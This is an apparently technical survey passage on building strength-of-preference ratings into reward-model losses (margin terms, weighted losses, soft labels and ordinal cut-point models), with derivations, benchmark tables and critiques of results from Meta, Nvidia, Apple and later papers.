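Strength rankings may still help with margins. One annotator's group can contain comparisons from many prompts, so the loss can require a quick choice between two programs to have a larger margin than a slow choice between two poems. This is sound only if speed indicates strength of preference in the same way for programs and poems. Putting them in separate groups would avoid a false comparison, but it would also remove the only link between their margins.

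## Three ways to put strength ratings into the loss

ResponseRank uses only the order of preference strengths. A more direct approach assigns a number to each strength rating, such as 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", and puts that number into the Bradley–Terry loss. Developers have subtracted the number from the margin, multiplied the loss by it, or turned the rating into a probability that the model should predict.

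Under the standard loss, the best margin for a pair is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of judges who prefer A. Each of the three changes shifts the best margin, so a margin of 2 no longer corresponds to the same p.

### Subtracting a margin term

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, Meta's report on its language models of that year, introduced the loss

−log σ(Δ − m)

where m depends on the strength rating. Their annotators chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better or unsure". In the stronger of two versions, m was 3, 2, 1 and 0 for these ratings. The aim was to teach the reward model to put more distance between responses that differ more.

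To find the best margin, suppose that all judges of a pair give the same strength rating, whichever response they choose. The expected loss is then

L(Δ) = −p log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ − m)

and its slope is zero when

p × σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p) × σ(m + Δ)

Write k = e^m and x = e^Δ. Clearing the fractions gives a quadratic equation,

(1 − p)x² − (2p − 1)kx − p = 0

and its positive root is

e^Δ = [(2p − 1)k + √((2p − 1)²k² + 4p(1 − p))] / (2(1 − p))

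With m = 0, the square root equals 1 and the formula reduces to p/(1 − p), the usual odds. The table gives the best margin for other values, with σ(Δ) in brackets.

| Judges who prefer A | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |
| 60% | 0.41 (60%) | 0.73 (68%) | 2.32 (91%) |
| 70% | 0.85 (70%) | 1.43 (81%) | 3.29 (96%) |
| 90% | 2.20 (90%) | 3.10 (96%) | 5.08 (99%) |

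If 70% of judges prefer A and all of them use the top rating, σ(Δ) is 96%, so it no longer equals the preference probability. A single temperature cannot correct this for all pairs, because m = 3 multiplies the margin by 5.7 when 60% of judges agree and by 2.3 when 90% do. Someone who knew m could solve for the preference probability p, but a new pair has no strength rating, so its m is unknown.

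The margin term doesn't enforce a minimum gap between the two scores, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as requiring one. With m = 3, the margin that minimizes the loss is only 2.32 when 60% of judges prefer A, and zero when they split evenly. The loss also keeps pushing on Δ after it passes m.

With only one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so the margin is still unbounded. In the earlier example, where a single pair trains alone from a margin of 0, the margin now approaches m + log(ηt), where η is the learning rate and t the number of steps. At ηt = 100, the margin is 4.6 for m = 0, 5.6 for m = 1 and 7.5 for m = 3. The last two margins differ by about 2, which matches the difference between the developer's two values of m.

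### Multiplying the loss by a weight

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a forerunner of Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset, moved the number outside the logarithm:

−m log σ(Δ)

Here m is a weight of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A "much better" comparison has the same effect on the total loss as three identical "slightly better" ones.

Let m_A be the average weight of the votes for A and m_B the average weight of the votes for B. The expected loss is

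L(Δ) = −p·m_A log σ(Δ) − (1 − p)·m_B log σ(−Δ)

Its slope is zero when p·m_A × (1 − σ(Δ)) = (1 − p)·m_B × σ(Δ), which gives

Δ = log( p·m_A / ((1 − p)·m_B) )

If the weights on the two sides are equal, they cancel, and the margin is the ordinary log-odds. If they differ, the margin is the log-odds of a weighted vote in which stronger preferences count for more. Suppose 60% of judges slightly prefer A, with weight 1, and 40% strongly prefer B, with weight 3. The totals are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for B, so Δ = log 0.5 = −0.69. The model ranks B first, and converting the margin to a probability gives only 33% of judges preferring A.

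That is wrong as a forecast of choices, but it may summarize how much people care better than a count of votes does, provided that one strong preference is worth three slight ones and that all annotators use the words in the same way. An annotator who says "much better" freely gets up to three times the influence of one who uses it sparingly.

In Wang and colleagues' data, such a minority would usually be dropped before training, because they averaged only the three most similar ratings for each pair, as in HelpSteer3. If three annotators slightly prefer A and two strongly prefer B, only the three ratings for A are averaged, and the pair enters training as "slightly better" for A. Weighted voting can still occur across different pairs that the network treats as similar.

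Because equal weights cancel, weighting does not help separate a trivial difference from an important one when nearly everyone agrees about both. With one label per pair, weighting affects the margin, but only by changing the speed of training. With weight m, the single-pair formula becomes Δ + e^Δ = 1 + mηt, so a weight of 3 eventually adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the margin.

The names of these losses are confusing. Wang and colleagues call their loss "Scaled Bradley-Terry" but still refer to the multiplier as a margin term. The important difference is whether the number is inside or outside the logarithm.

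### How hard each loss pulls

The two losses also differ in which pairs they affect most. The table shows the size of each loss's slope, which determines how strongly the loss pushes up the margin of a pair rated "much better".

| Current margin | Standard loss | Margin term, m = 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
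| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The weighted loss has up to three times the gradient of the standard loss on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, while the margin term barely changes the gradient there. The margin term matters more on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a large gap. Once Δ is well above m, −log σ(Δ − m) is close to e^m × e^(−Δ), so m = 3 acts like a weight of about 20.

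Wang and colleagues defend their weighted loss by comparing its value with that of the margin loss. When a model gives a margin of 1 to a pair rated "much better", the loss is 2.13 with the margin term and 0.94 with the weight. They worry that the higher value could push the model away from a prediction that is already correct. But a loss changes the network only through its slope, and here the two slopes are nearly equal and both losses raise the margin. Their better argument is that annotators make more mistakes on pairs they rate as slightly different, and weighting reduces the influence of those mistakes.

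### Replacing the label with a probability

The third method keeps the standard loss and softens the label. For a pair in which the annotator chose A, the loss is

−t log σ(Δ) − (1 − t) log σ(−Δ)

where the target t depends on the strength rating. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple's 2024 report, used targets of 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". This is label smoothing with an amount that depends on the rating, and the slope, σ(Δ) − t, is zero at

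Δ = log(t/(1 − t))

For Apple's four targets, this gives margins of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. A pair with only one label therefore has a finite best margin, unlike under the other two losses. But the developer chose the targets, so the 4.8-to-1 ratio between the margins for significant and negligible preferences comes from that choice, not from the annotations.

When several judges label a pair, the loss depends only on the average target. Suppose 70% prefer A, 30% prefer B, and all of them rate their choice "better". The average target for A is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.64, which gives a margin of 0.58, while the true log-odds are log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The margin is smaller because the judges' doubt enters the loss twice, through the split vote and through the softened labels.

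#### When soft labels keep the log-odds

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, state the condition under which this doesn't happen. Let Z be the target assigned to one annotator's answer, a number between 0 and 1. The condition is

average of Z over annotators = fraction of the population that prefers A

The loss is linear in Z, so replacing each target with the average doesn't change the expected loss. If the condition holds, the best margin is therefore the population's log-odds, as with ordinary labels. Binary labels satisfy the condition automatically, since Z is 1 for a fraction p of annotators and 0 for the rest. A scale that allows ties can satisfy it too. If 80% of people prefer A, then 60% of annotators could answer "better" (Z = 1) and 40% "same" (Z = 0.5), which averages to 0.8. Liu and colleagues prove that suitable answers exist for any set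 of levels. This requires the population's share to lie between the lowest and highest levels, so Apple's targets could not represent a pair on which 98% of people agree.

Annotators may not give suitable answers, even if such answers exist. Liu and colleagues suggest changing the instructions so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. Annotators would then estimate how other people would vote instead of reporting how strong their own preference is.

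If 98% of people prefer a summary without a typo to the same summary with one, an accurate annotator following the new instructions chooses the highest level. Asked about strength, the same person would say "slightly better". A margin trained on forecasts is still a log-odds, while a margin trained on strength ratings is closer to what many users want it to mean but no longer predicts choices.

Forecasts contain less noise than binary labels. In the example with 80% agreement, the variance is 0.16 for a binary label and 0.06 for the label with ties. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that finer labels that satisfy the condition never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise. In their experiments, finer labels also gave more accurate reward models on both familiar and unfamiliar data. One of the four kinds of label they compared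 was the exact preference probability, which real annotators could not supply.

Developers can also take soft labels from vote counts. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of the true preference probability, such as the share of several raters who chose a response. A vote share from randomly chosen raters satisfies the condition without special instructions, but it contains no information about strength.

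Apple's targets look high as forecasts. On a four-level scale with almost the same wording, one of Meta's Llama 2 reward models, trained without a margin term, agreed with the annotator on 79%, 67%, 60% and 55% of pairs, from the strongest rating to the weakest. Apple's targets are 10 to 18 percentage points higher. The comparison is rough because Apple used different annotators, and because a reward model makes mistakes, so people may agree with one another more often than a model agrees with them.

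### The same votes under each loss

Three example pairs show how the methods differ. In the first, 98% of judges prefer the summary without a typo, and every judge calls the difference slight. In the second, 98% prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice, and every judge calls the difference large. In the third, 60% slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. The margin term and the weight are each 1 for a slight preference and 3 for a strong one, while the target is 0.75 for a slight preference and 0.95 for a strong one.

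| Loss | Typo | Dangerous advice | Split vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.41 |
| Margin term | 4.9 | 6.9 | 0.40 |
| Weighted | 3.9 | 3.9 | −0.69 |
| Soft labels | 1.0 | 2.6 | −0.12 |

The weighted loss, like the standard loss, gives the typo and the dangerous advice the same margin. The margin term and the soft labels give them different margins, and the difference depends on the numbers the developer picked. On the split vote, the weighted loss and the soft labels favour B, but the margin term still favours A. The margin term limits how much more a strong vote can count, because the slope of the loss cannot exceed 1. With the margin term, B would win with its 40% of the vote if the voters who preferred A had called their preference negligible (m = 0). The best margin would then be −0.48.

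### Effects on ranking accuracy

Most tests of these losses measure how often the reward model ranks pairs correctly, and the gains have been small and inconsistent. Touvron and colleagues compared their helpfulness reward model with no margin term, with small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0), and with margins three times as large.

| Strength rating of test pairs | No margin term | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
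| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Accuracy improved most on the clearest pairs, by up to 1.6 percentage points. The larger term slightly reduced accuracy on near-ties, where m is 0 in every version, so the drop must come from training the same network on the other pairs. The researchers held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches of annotations. Even with 14,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 63% would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, although testing all the versions on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

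A standard reward model is trained without strength ratings or a margin term, but its accuracy still rises steeply with the strength rating and is highest on the pairs that people find most different.

Wang and colleagues compared the three losses that need no soft labels (standard, margin term and weighted) on 6,766 training pairs. They started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter language model. In a second set of runs, they first trained the model by regression to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The table gives the RewardBench scores.

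| Loss | From scratch | After regression training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin term | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The weighted loss did best both times. The regression model scored 93.0 before further training. Training it further with the standard loss lowered that score slightly, the margin term left it unchanged, and the weighted loss raised it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weighted loss uses the strength ratings most effectively.

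The evidence for this is modest. The researchers tried three learning rates for each loss, tested up to four checkpoints per run on RewardBench, and reported the best score, so every method had several chances to score well by luck. The benchmark has 2,985 pairs, so a score near 92% has a standard error of about half a point. The advantage also varied by category. With training from scratch, the weighted loss scored 3.2 points higher than the standard loss on difficult chat pairs but 1.9 points lower on reasoning. When the researchers applied the same three versions to DPO, which trains the language model directly, the resulting models scored 52.8 (standard), 52.6 (margin term) and 52.9 (weighted) on Arena-Hard, with uncertainty of nearly 3 points either way.

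The ratings were noisy. Annotators agreed only moderately on direction and strength, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Using only the three most similar ratings for each pair, and dropping pairs on which even those disagreed widely, raised kappa to 0.84. Leaving the dropped pairs in lowered the reward model's best RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the ratings as well lowered it to 92.3.

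Developers who lack strength ratings sometimes derive them from separate grades. In Lambert's example, one response is graded 5 and the other 2, so m would be 3. In HelpSteer2, the strength rating correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness grades. But when both responses had the same grade, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, and a margin based on grades would miss all of these. Weighted training on pairs derived from grades scored 92.9, compared with 93.7 for the collected preferences.

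#### Later comparisons

In a more recent comparison, none of the three methods was consistently best. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that all three rely on hand-picked numbers and lack a model of how people assign ratings. They used the methods as baselines for a loss that learns its thresholds from the data. The table gives the baselines' overall scores for three language models and two training datasets.

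| Training data and model | RM-Bench: margin term | RM-Bench: weighted | RM-Bench: soft labels | RewardBench: margin term | RewardBench: weighted | RewardBench: soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 62.1% | 58.8% | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 63.0% | 53.5% | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr-7B | 62.5% | 60.5% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
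| HelpSteer3, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 67.3% | 67.1% | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr-7B | 60.9% | 60.7% | 58.7% | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% |

Of the twelve comparisons, the weighted loss came first in five, the margin term in four and soft labels in three. On average, the margin term was slightly ahead on RM-Bench and the weighted loss slightly ahead on RewardBench. Soft labels had the lowest average on both benchmarks, yet they scored best on both for Zephyr trained on HelpSteer2. With Llama-3.1-8B, soft labels scored 8 points lower than the margin term on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, but 3.4 points higher after training on HelpSteer3.

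Long training may be one reason for such large swings. Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight epochs, whereas Wang and colleagues found that more than one epoch on their preference data led to overfitting and lower RewardBench scores. The comparison also leaves out the standard loss, so it cannot show whether any of the three methods is better than ignoring the ratings.

By contrast, Apple's 2024 report states that soft labels worked better than Llama 2's margin term, but it doesn't say by how much. Apple also trained the same network to predict separate grades for truthfulness, harmlessness, length and instruction following, and found that this improved accuracy. Its 2025 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes a similar combination of a preference loss and separate grades.

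Other developers have stayed with the standard loss. Nvidia introduced the weighted version, but its report *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained for one epoch on the plain Bradley–Terry objective. Lambert writes that using the strength of preferences "has not converged as a standard practice".

### Scores that split into two clusters

A change that barely affects accuracy can still greatly affect the scores. Touvron and colleagues plotted the scores of their test responses and found that the margin term had pushed the scores towards the extremes. The scores formed two clusters, and the split was more pronounced with the larger margin term.

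The formula for the best margin offers a likely explanation. Near an even split, the margin rises with the share of judges who prefer A, and it does so (1 + e^m)/2 times as fast as under the standard loss. For m = 3, that is about ten times as fast, so the best margin is 0.41 instead of 0.04 when 51% of judges prefer A, and 2.3 when 60% do. Because a small majority is enough to move two responses far apart, few pairs with a large m have margins near zero.

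In reinforcement learning, two responses in the same cluster get similar rewards even if one is noticeably better, while moving from the lower cluster to the higher one greatly increases the reward. Touvron and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts and recommended more work on calibrating rewards. They standardised the scores before using them, but that does not merge the two clusters.

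Large margins also appeared in Nvidia's experiments with the weighted loss. The best reward model that Wang and colleagues trained gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one. They released it as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which Xu and Kankanhalli later found to be very overconfident on Anthropic's data. Besides the weighted loss, another possible cause is that the researchers moved the network's weights further after training, in the direction weighted training had taken them. This extrapolation raised the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 94.1 and probably widened the margins.

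### Meta drops the margin term

Meta removed the margin term for the next generation of models because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), improvements had diminished as the amount of data grew. One possible explanation is that the ratings partly served as a proxy for how often people agree on a choice. People agree more often about large differences, and with enough comparisons a network can learn how often they agree from the choices alone. The ratings had also become less varied. Touvron and colleagues observed that, as their chat models improved, annotators rated more and more pairs as nearly equal, and the margin term is zero for those pairs.

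Meta still collected strength ratings, but used them as a filter. It trained the Llama 3 reward model only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". This is a weighted loss with a weight of 1 for the top two ratings and 0 for the bottom two, so the formula for weighted losses applies. If 60% of judges slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, the filter removes every vote for A. All the remaining votes are for B, so the margin that minimises the loss is infinite in B's favour.

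In practice, most pairs have a single label, so the effect appears across similar pairs instead of within one. Annotators disagree most when preferences are weak, so removing weak preferences leaves a dataset with more agreement than the population has. A model that fits this dataset well will overstate how often people agree about ordinary pairs.

Liu and colleagues criticise the filter for discarding comparisons that annotators spent time on, and for treating "significantly better" and "better" as the same. In one experiment, they replaced some clear preferences with ties, labelled 0.5, while keeping the number of training pairs fixed. Including a certain proportion of ties improved the reward model. A tie provides information that a clear preference does not, because its loss is lowest when the margin is exactly zero, which keeps the scores of two similar responses close together.

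### Margins that a model computes

Strength ratings cost money, so several researchers compute m automatically. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimates the strength of each preference from reward models and uses the estimate as a margin term. On pairs with strong preferences, the margin term alone helped only slightly, because the scores were already far apart. Combining it with soft labels worked better. The soft labels kept the training loss from falling too quickly, and the researchers believe this led the model to learn more general features.

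*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts m according to the reward model's confidence and reports better accuracy than training without it. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) also adapts the margin during training, aiming to reduce overfitting to noisy labels. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) derives margins from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger.

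These methods may improve rankings, but a margin term that comes from a reward model is in that model's arbitrary units. Suppose a first reward model gives a pair a margin of 1, and a developer uses this as m when training a second. If 70% of judges prefer A, the second model's best margin is 1.43. If the first model had trained for longer and reached a margin of 2 on the same labels, the second model's best margin would be 2.31, even though the judges' preferences were the same. A human strength rating at least adds information from outside the model, whereas a computed rating carries over the scale produced by the first model's training run.

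## When strength ratings fix the scale

The margin term, the weight and the soft label all use numbers that the developer picks. Ordinal models instead predict the strength rating and learn from the data how large a margin usually goes with "slightly better" or "much better".

### Ratings as intervals

In an ordinal model, a judge who compares A with B forms an impression V = Δ + ε. The noise ε follows the standard logistic distribution, so V is positive with probability σ(Δ), as in the Bradley–Terry model. The judge reports only the interval into which V falls. On a symmetric seven-point scale, three cut points c₁ < c₂ < c₃ and their negatives separate the intervals. V lies above c with probability σ(Δ − c), which gives

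P(A much better) = σ(Δ − c₃)

P(A better) = σ(Δ − c₂) − σ(Δ − c₃)

P(A slightly better) = σ(Δ − c₁) − σ(Δ − c₂)

P(about the same) = σ(Δ + c₁) − σ(Δ − c₁)

Replacing Δ with −Δ gives the ratings in favour of B. The loss for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rating that the annotator actually gave, and training adjusts the network and the cut points together. With cut points at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the model predicts these ratings:

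| Rating | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 4.7% | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| A better | 13.5% | 25.8% | 31.8% |
| A slightly better | 19.5% | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| About the same | 24.5% | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| B slightly better | 19.5% | 10.7% | 1.8% |
| B better | 13.5% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| B much better | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

A cut point is the margin at which half of the ratings are at or above the corresponding strength level. Here c₃ = 3, so at a margin of 3, half of the judges say "much better".

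For the top rating, the loss is −log σ(Δ − c₃), which is Llama 2's margin term with m = c₃, and it keeps falling as the margin Δ grows. Each of the other ratings covers an interval from a to b. The slope of its loss is σ(Δ − a) + σ(Δ − b) − 1, which is zero at the midpoint, so the loss is lowest there. With these cut points held fixed, the loss for a single "slightly better" rating is lowest at a margin of 1, and the loss for a single "better" rating is lowest at 2.25.

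Under the standard loss, the summary with a typo and the dangerous medical advice got the same margin of 3.9. With strength ratings, the best margin is about 1.0 if 98% of judges prefer the clean summary and all of them call the difference slight, and 6.9 if 98% prefer the safe advice and all of them call the difference large. The margin of 1.0 fits poorly, because the model then predicts that 18% of judges will prefer the summary with the typo, and only 2% do. A model with the same noise for every pair cannot fit judges who nearly always agree and always call the difference slight.

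When judges can declare a tie, the margin is also no longer the log-odds of choosing A over B. At Δ = 1 in the table, 62% favour A and 18% favour B, so the log-odds are 1.23. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) notes that, among judges with a preference, the share choosing A does not follow a logistic curve in Δ. Davidson's 1970 model, which handles ties differently, keeps the logistic curve.

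### Margins measured in cut points

As with plain choices, the data don't determine the unit of utility, so the model sets the noise scale to 1 by convention. Changing the unit multiplies margins and cut points by the same number, so their ratio doesn't depend on this convention. In the example, Δ = 1 is one third of c₃, so the gap between the responses is a third of the gap at which half of judges say "much better".

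The ratio also stays the same when annotators differ only in how noisy they are, even though the margin changes. If a second group has the same utilities and the same standard for "much better" but twice the noise, the fitted margin falls from 1 to 0.5 and the fitted c₃ from 3 to 1.5, so the ratio is still one third.

Ratings can even reveal differences in noise that don't show up in choices. Suppose one pair has a utility gap of 1 and a noise scale of 1, and another has a gap of 2 and a noise scale of 2. If judges only choose between A and B, 73% pick A in both cases. If they give ratings, with cut points at utility gaps of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, 12% call A much better in the first pair and 38% do in the second. The share who call B much better also rises, from 2% to 8%.

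This works only if "much better" stands for the same utility gap on both prompts. If annotators apply a standard twice as high on the noisier prompt, the two sets of ratings are identical. Khorasani and colleagues also point out that if the spacing of the cut points can vary freely between prompts, it can offset any change in noise scale.

### Forerunners since 1967

Ordinal models of comparisons are much older than reward models. Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties in 1967, as Agresti (1992) recounts. Their model has three outcomes and one cut point on each side of zero. *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (Tutz, 1986) covers ordered ratings of preference strength, with ties as a special case. It derives the model from random utilities and examines when the scale is unique.

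*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) sets out the symmetric cut-point model for any number of ratings and applies it to data from 303 students in Vienna. The students compared six universities for a possible semester abroad and could state no preference. With normally distributed noise, the fitted values are 0.998 for London and 0.566 for Paris, with a cut point of 0.153. The model predicts that 61% prefer London, 28% prefer Paris and 11% have no preference, and the observed shares were 61%, 30% and 9%. London's lead over Paris is 2.8 times the cut point. Logistic noise would increase the lead and the cut point by a similar factor, so the ratio would hardly change.

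Cattelan also describes how to handle people who use the same rating words differently. A model can give different groups their own cut points or let the cut points vary from person to person. Cut points also show how readily people use each rating. In the Vienna data, only about 12% of students would state no preference between two equally attractive universities.

Afsharrad and colleagues describe their ordinal reward model as "the first principled mathematical framework" for using such ratings in reward model training. They also write that researchers had not applied ordinal regression to preference learning. This second claim is wrong as stated, because their likelihood is the model that Tutz and Agresti had worked out decades earlier for ordinal comparisons, with a neural network supplying the scores. The paper cites general work on ordinal regression from the 1980s, but not Rao and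 Kupper, Tutz or Agresti.

Nor was the idea new to language models. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) used a Bradley–Terry model with ties, although it had no human dataset with real ties to test it on. Liu and colleagues, who gave the condition under which soft labels keep the log-odds, objected that such models add a number that developers have to tune. Learning the cut points from data answers this objection. The contribution in 2026 is therefore narrower than the claim, though still useful: a neural reward model with learned cut points for seven ratings, an analysis of its scale, and experiments on human data. (*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses "ordinal" differently, for a model that predicts a distribution of quality grades for each single response.)

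### Why the cut points need a penalty

Learning the cut points brings back the problem of unlimited growth on data that the model can fit perfectly. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every margin lies in the interval for its rating, multiplying all the scores and cut points by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the number grows. For a pair rated "slightly better", the effect is:

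| Multiplier | Margin | Interval for "slightly better" | Probability of that rating | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 46.2% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 84.8% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 to 15 | 98.7% | 0.01 |

The ratio of the margin to each cut point is the same in every row, so the ratings determine their relative sizes even though the overall scale has no limit.

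The theorem requires every pair to fall into the correct one of seven intervals, which is stricter than requiring a correct ranking. A pair in the wrong interval adds a loss that grows in proportion to the multiplier, so the best scale is finite. In a run on HelpSteer3, the model predicted only about 85% of the training ratings exactly, so the condition did not strictly hold. Without a penalty, the cut points still grew throughout training, but a finite run cannot show whether they would eventually have stopped.

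To keep them finite, the researchers add λ times the sum of the squared cut points to the loss. The developer's choice of λ then helps to set the scale. Consider a scale with only three ratings and one cut point c on each side of zero. Half of the pairs are ties with a margin of exactly 0, and the other half have margins so large that their loss is negligible. The objective is the average loss plus 2λc², and it is lowest when

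c × (e^c − e^(−c))/2 = 1/(8λ)

This gives c = 1.03 for λ = 0.1 and c = 0.35 for λ = 1. The ratings are the same in both cases, but the cut point differs threefold.

Afsharrad and colleagues argue that the penalty also fixes the scale of the scores, because scores and cut points are linked in the loss. That is true for the middle ratings, where the best margin lies between two cut points. For "much better" there is no upper cut point, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If the network can raise those margins without changing the others, the penalty doesn't stop it.

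With the penalty (λ = 0.1 or 1), scores in the evaluation data settled between about 0 and 2 for chosen responses and between about −1 and −2 for rejected ones. Without it, the two groups kept moving apart. With λ = 0.1, the cut points sometimes stayed steady for a long time and then jumped to new values. Scores were unreliable during these jumps, so the researchers excluded those checkpoints. A margin from one stable period may therefore not be comparable with a margin from the next.

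### Ranking accuracy

The symmetric ordinal model had the best average RewardBench score in three of six settings. For each setting, the table compares it with the best of the three earlier losses (margin term, weighted or soft labels).

| Training data and model | Ordinal model | Best earlier loss |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3.1-8B | 84.3% | 80.2% (margin term) |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral-7B | 77.9% | 80.0% (weighted) |
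| HelpSteer2, Zephyr-7B | 76.8% | 80.7% (soft labels) |
| HelpSteer3, Llama-3.1-8B | 80.7% | 80.5% (soft labels) |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral-7B | 74.9% | 75.6% (weighted) |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr-7B | 76.4% | 73.0% (weighted) |

Picking the best earlier loss after seeing the results favours the earlier losses, since developers don't know in advance which will score highest. Averaged over the six settings, the ordinal model scored 78.5%, the weighted loss 76.8%, the margin term 75.4% and soft labels 73.8%. On RM-Bench, the ordinal model came first in four of six settings.

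Each method was trained only once per setting, and another experiment in the same paper suggests how much such runs can vary. The researchers randomly moved some or all of the HelpSteer2 training ratings up or down one level and retrained the Llama model. It scored 84.3% on RewardBench with the original ratings, and 82.8%, 82.9%, 80.8% and 84.6% with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of them moved. Afsharrad and colleagues do not consider these differences meaningful. By that standard, an average lead of less than two points over the weighted loss is weak evidence.

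The paper attributes the model's robustness to cut points that adapt to biased ratings. But the shifts went up and down equally often, so there was no consistent bias to adapt to. A one-level shift also never reverses a preference; at most, it turns "slightly better" into "about the same". More likely, ranking accuracy depends mainly on which response annotators preferred, and little on the exact strength they reported.

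### Fitting cut points afterwards

Ranking accuracy doesn't show whether the model has learned how strong preferences are, so Afsharrad and colleagues had it predict the strength rating. For comparison, they took reward models trained with the three earlier losses, froze them, and then fitted cut points to their margins. All the models used Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2, with 8,677 training pairs and 448 test pairs.

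| Training | Exact rating | Within one level | Within two levels | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, cut points learned jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |
| Margin term, cut points afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, cut points afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Weighted, cut points afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |

The paper also gives higher figures for HelpSteer3 validation data, about 55% exact and 85% within one level, compared with 29.7% and 72.5% on the HelpSteer2 test set. HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many training pairs, which may partly explain the better predictions.

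The researchers conclude that cut points fitted afterwards cannot recover what joint training learns. But the three comparison models did so badly that the fitting procedure is suspect. Khorasani and colleagues found that 22% of HelpSteer2 training pairs are ties. If the test set has a similar share, always answering "about the same" would be exactly right more often than any of the three models.

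One likely cause is that the researchers fitted the cut points on the same pairs they had used to train the network. Five epochs of training can inflate the margins on those pairs far more than on new ones, so the cut points end up too far apart for the test set. The margin-term model, for example, predicted 29.2% of training ratings exactly and 77.8% within one level, much better than its test results.

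The procedure also kept the noise scale at 1. If training has tripled all the margins, moving the cut points outwards puts them in the right place, but the model still assumes too little noise around each margin. Replacing σ(Δ − c) with σ((Δ − c)/T) would fix this by adding one parameter, T. A fairer test would fit both T and the cut points on held-out pairs. Joint training could still perform better, but the published comparison does not establish that.

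### Smaller errors or a smaller scale

In a separate comparison with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, Afsharrad and colleagues measured how much higher the rejected response scored when a model ranked a RewardBench pair incorrectly. The average gap was 3.83 for the standard model and 0.50 for the ordinal model, a fall of 87%. They interpret this as better calibration and expect more reliable rewards for reinforcement learning.

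These are raw score differences, not corrected for the two models' scales. The penalty restrains the ordinal model's scores, but the standard model has no comparable constraint. Dividing all the standard model's scores by 7.6 would also reduce its average error to 0.50, without changing any rankings.

The largest errors were about 20 for the standard model and 2.5 for the ordinal one, each about five times that model's average error. This is also consistent with the models differing mainly in scale, but it is only a rough check because it uses two numbers from each distribution. A proper check would divide each model's errors by its average margin over all pairs, or fit a temperature to each model first.

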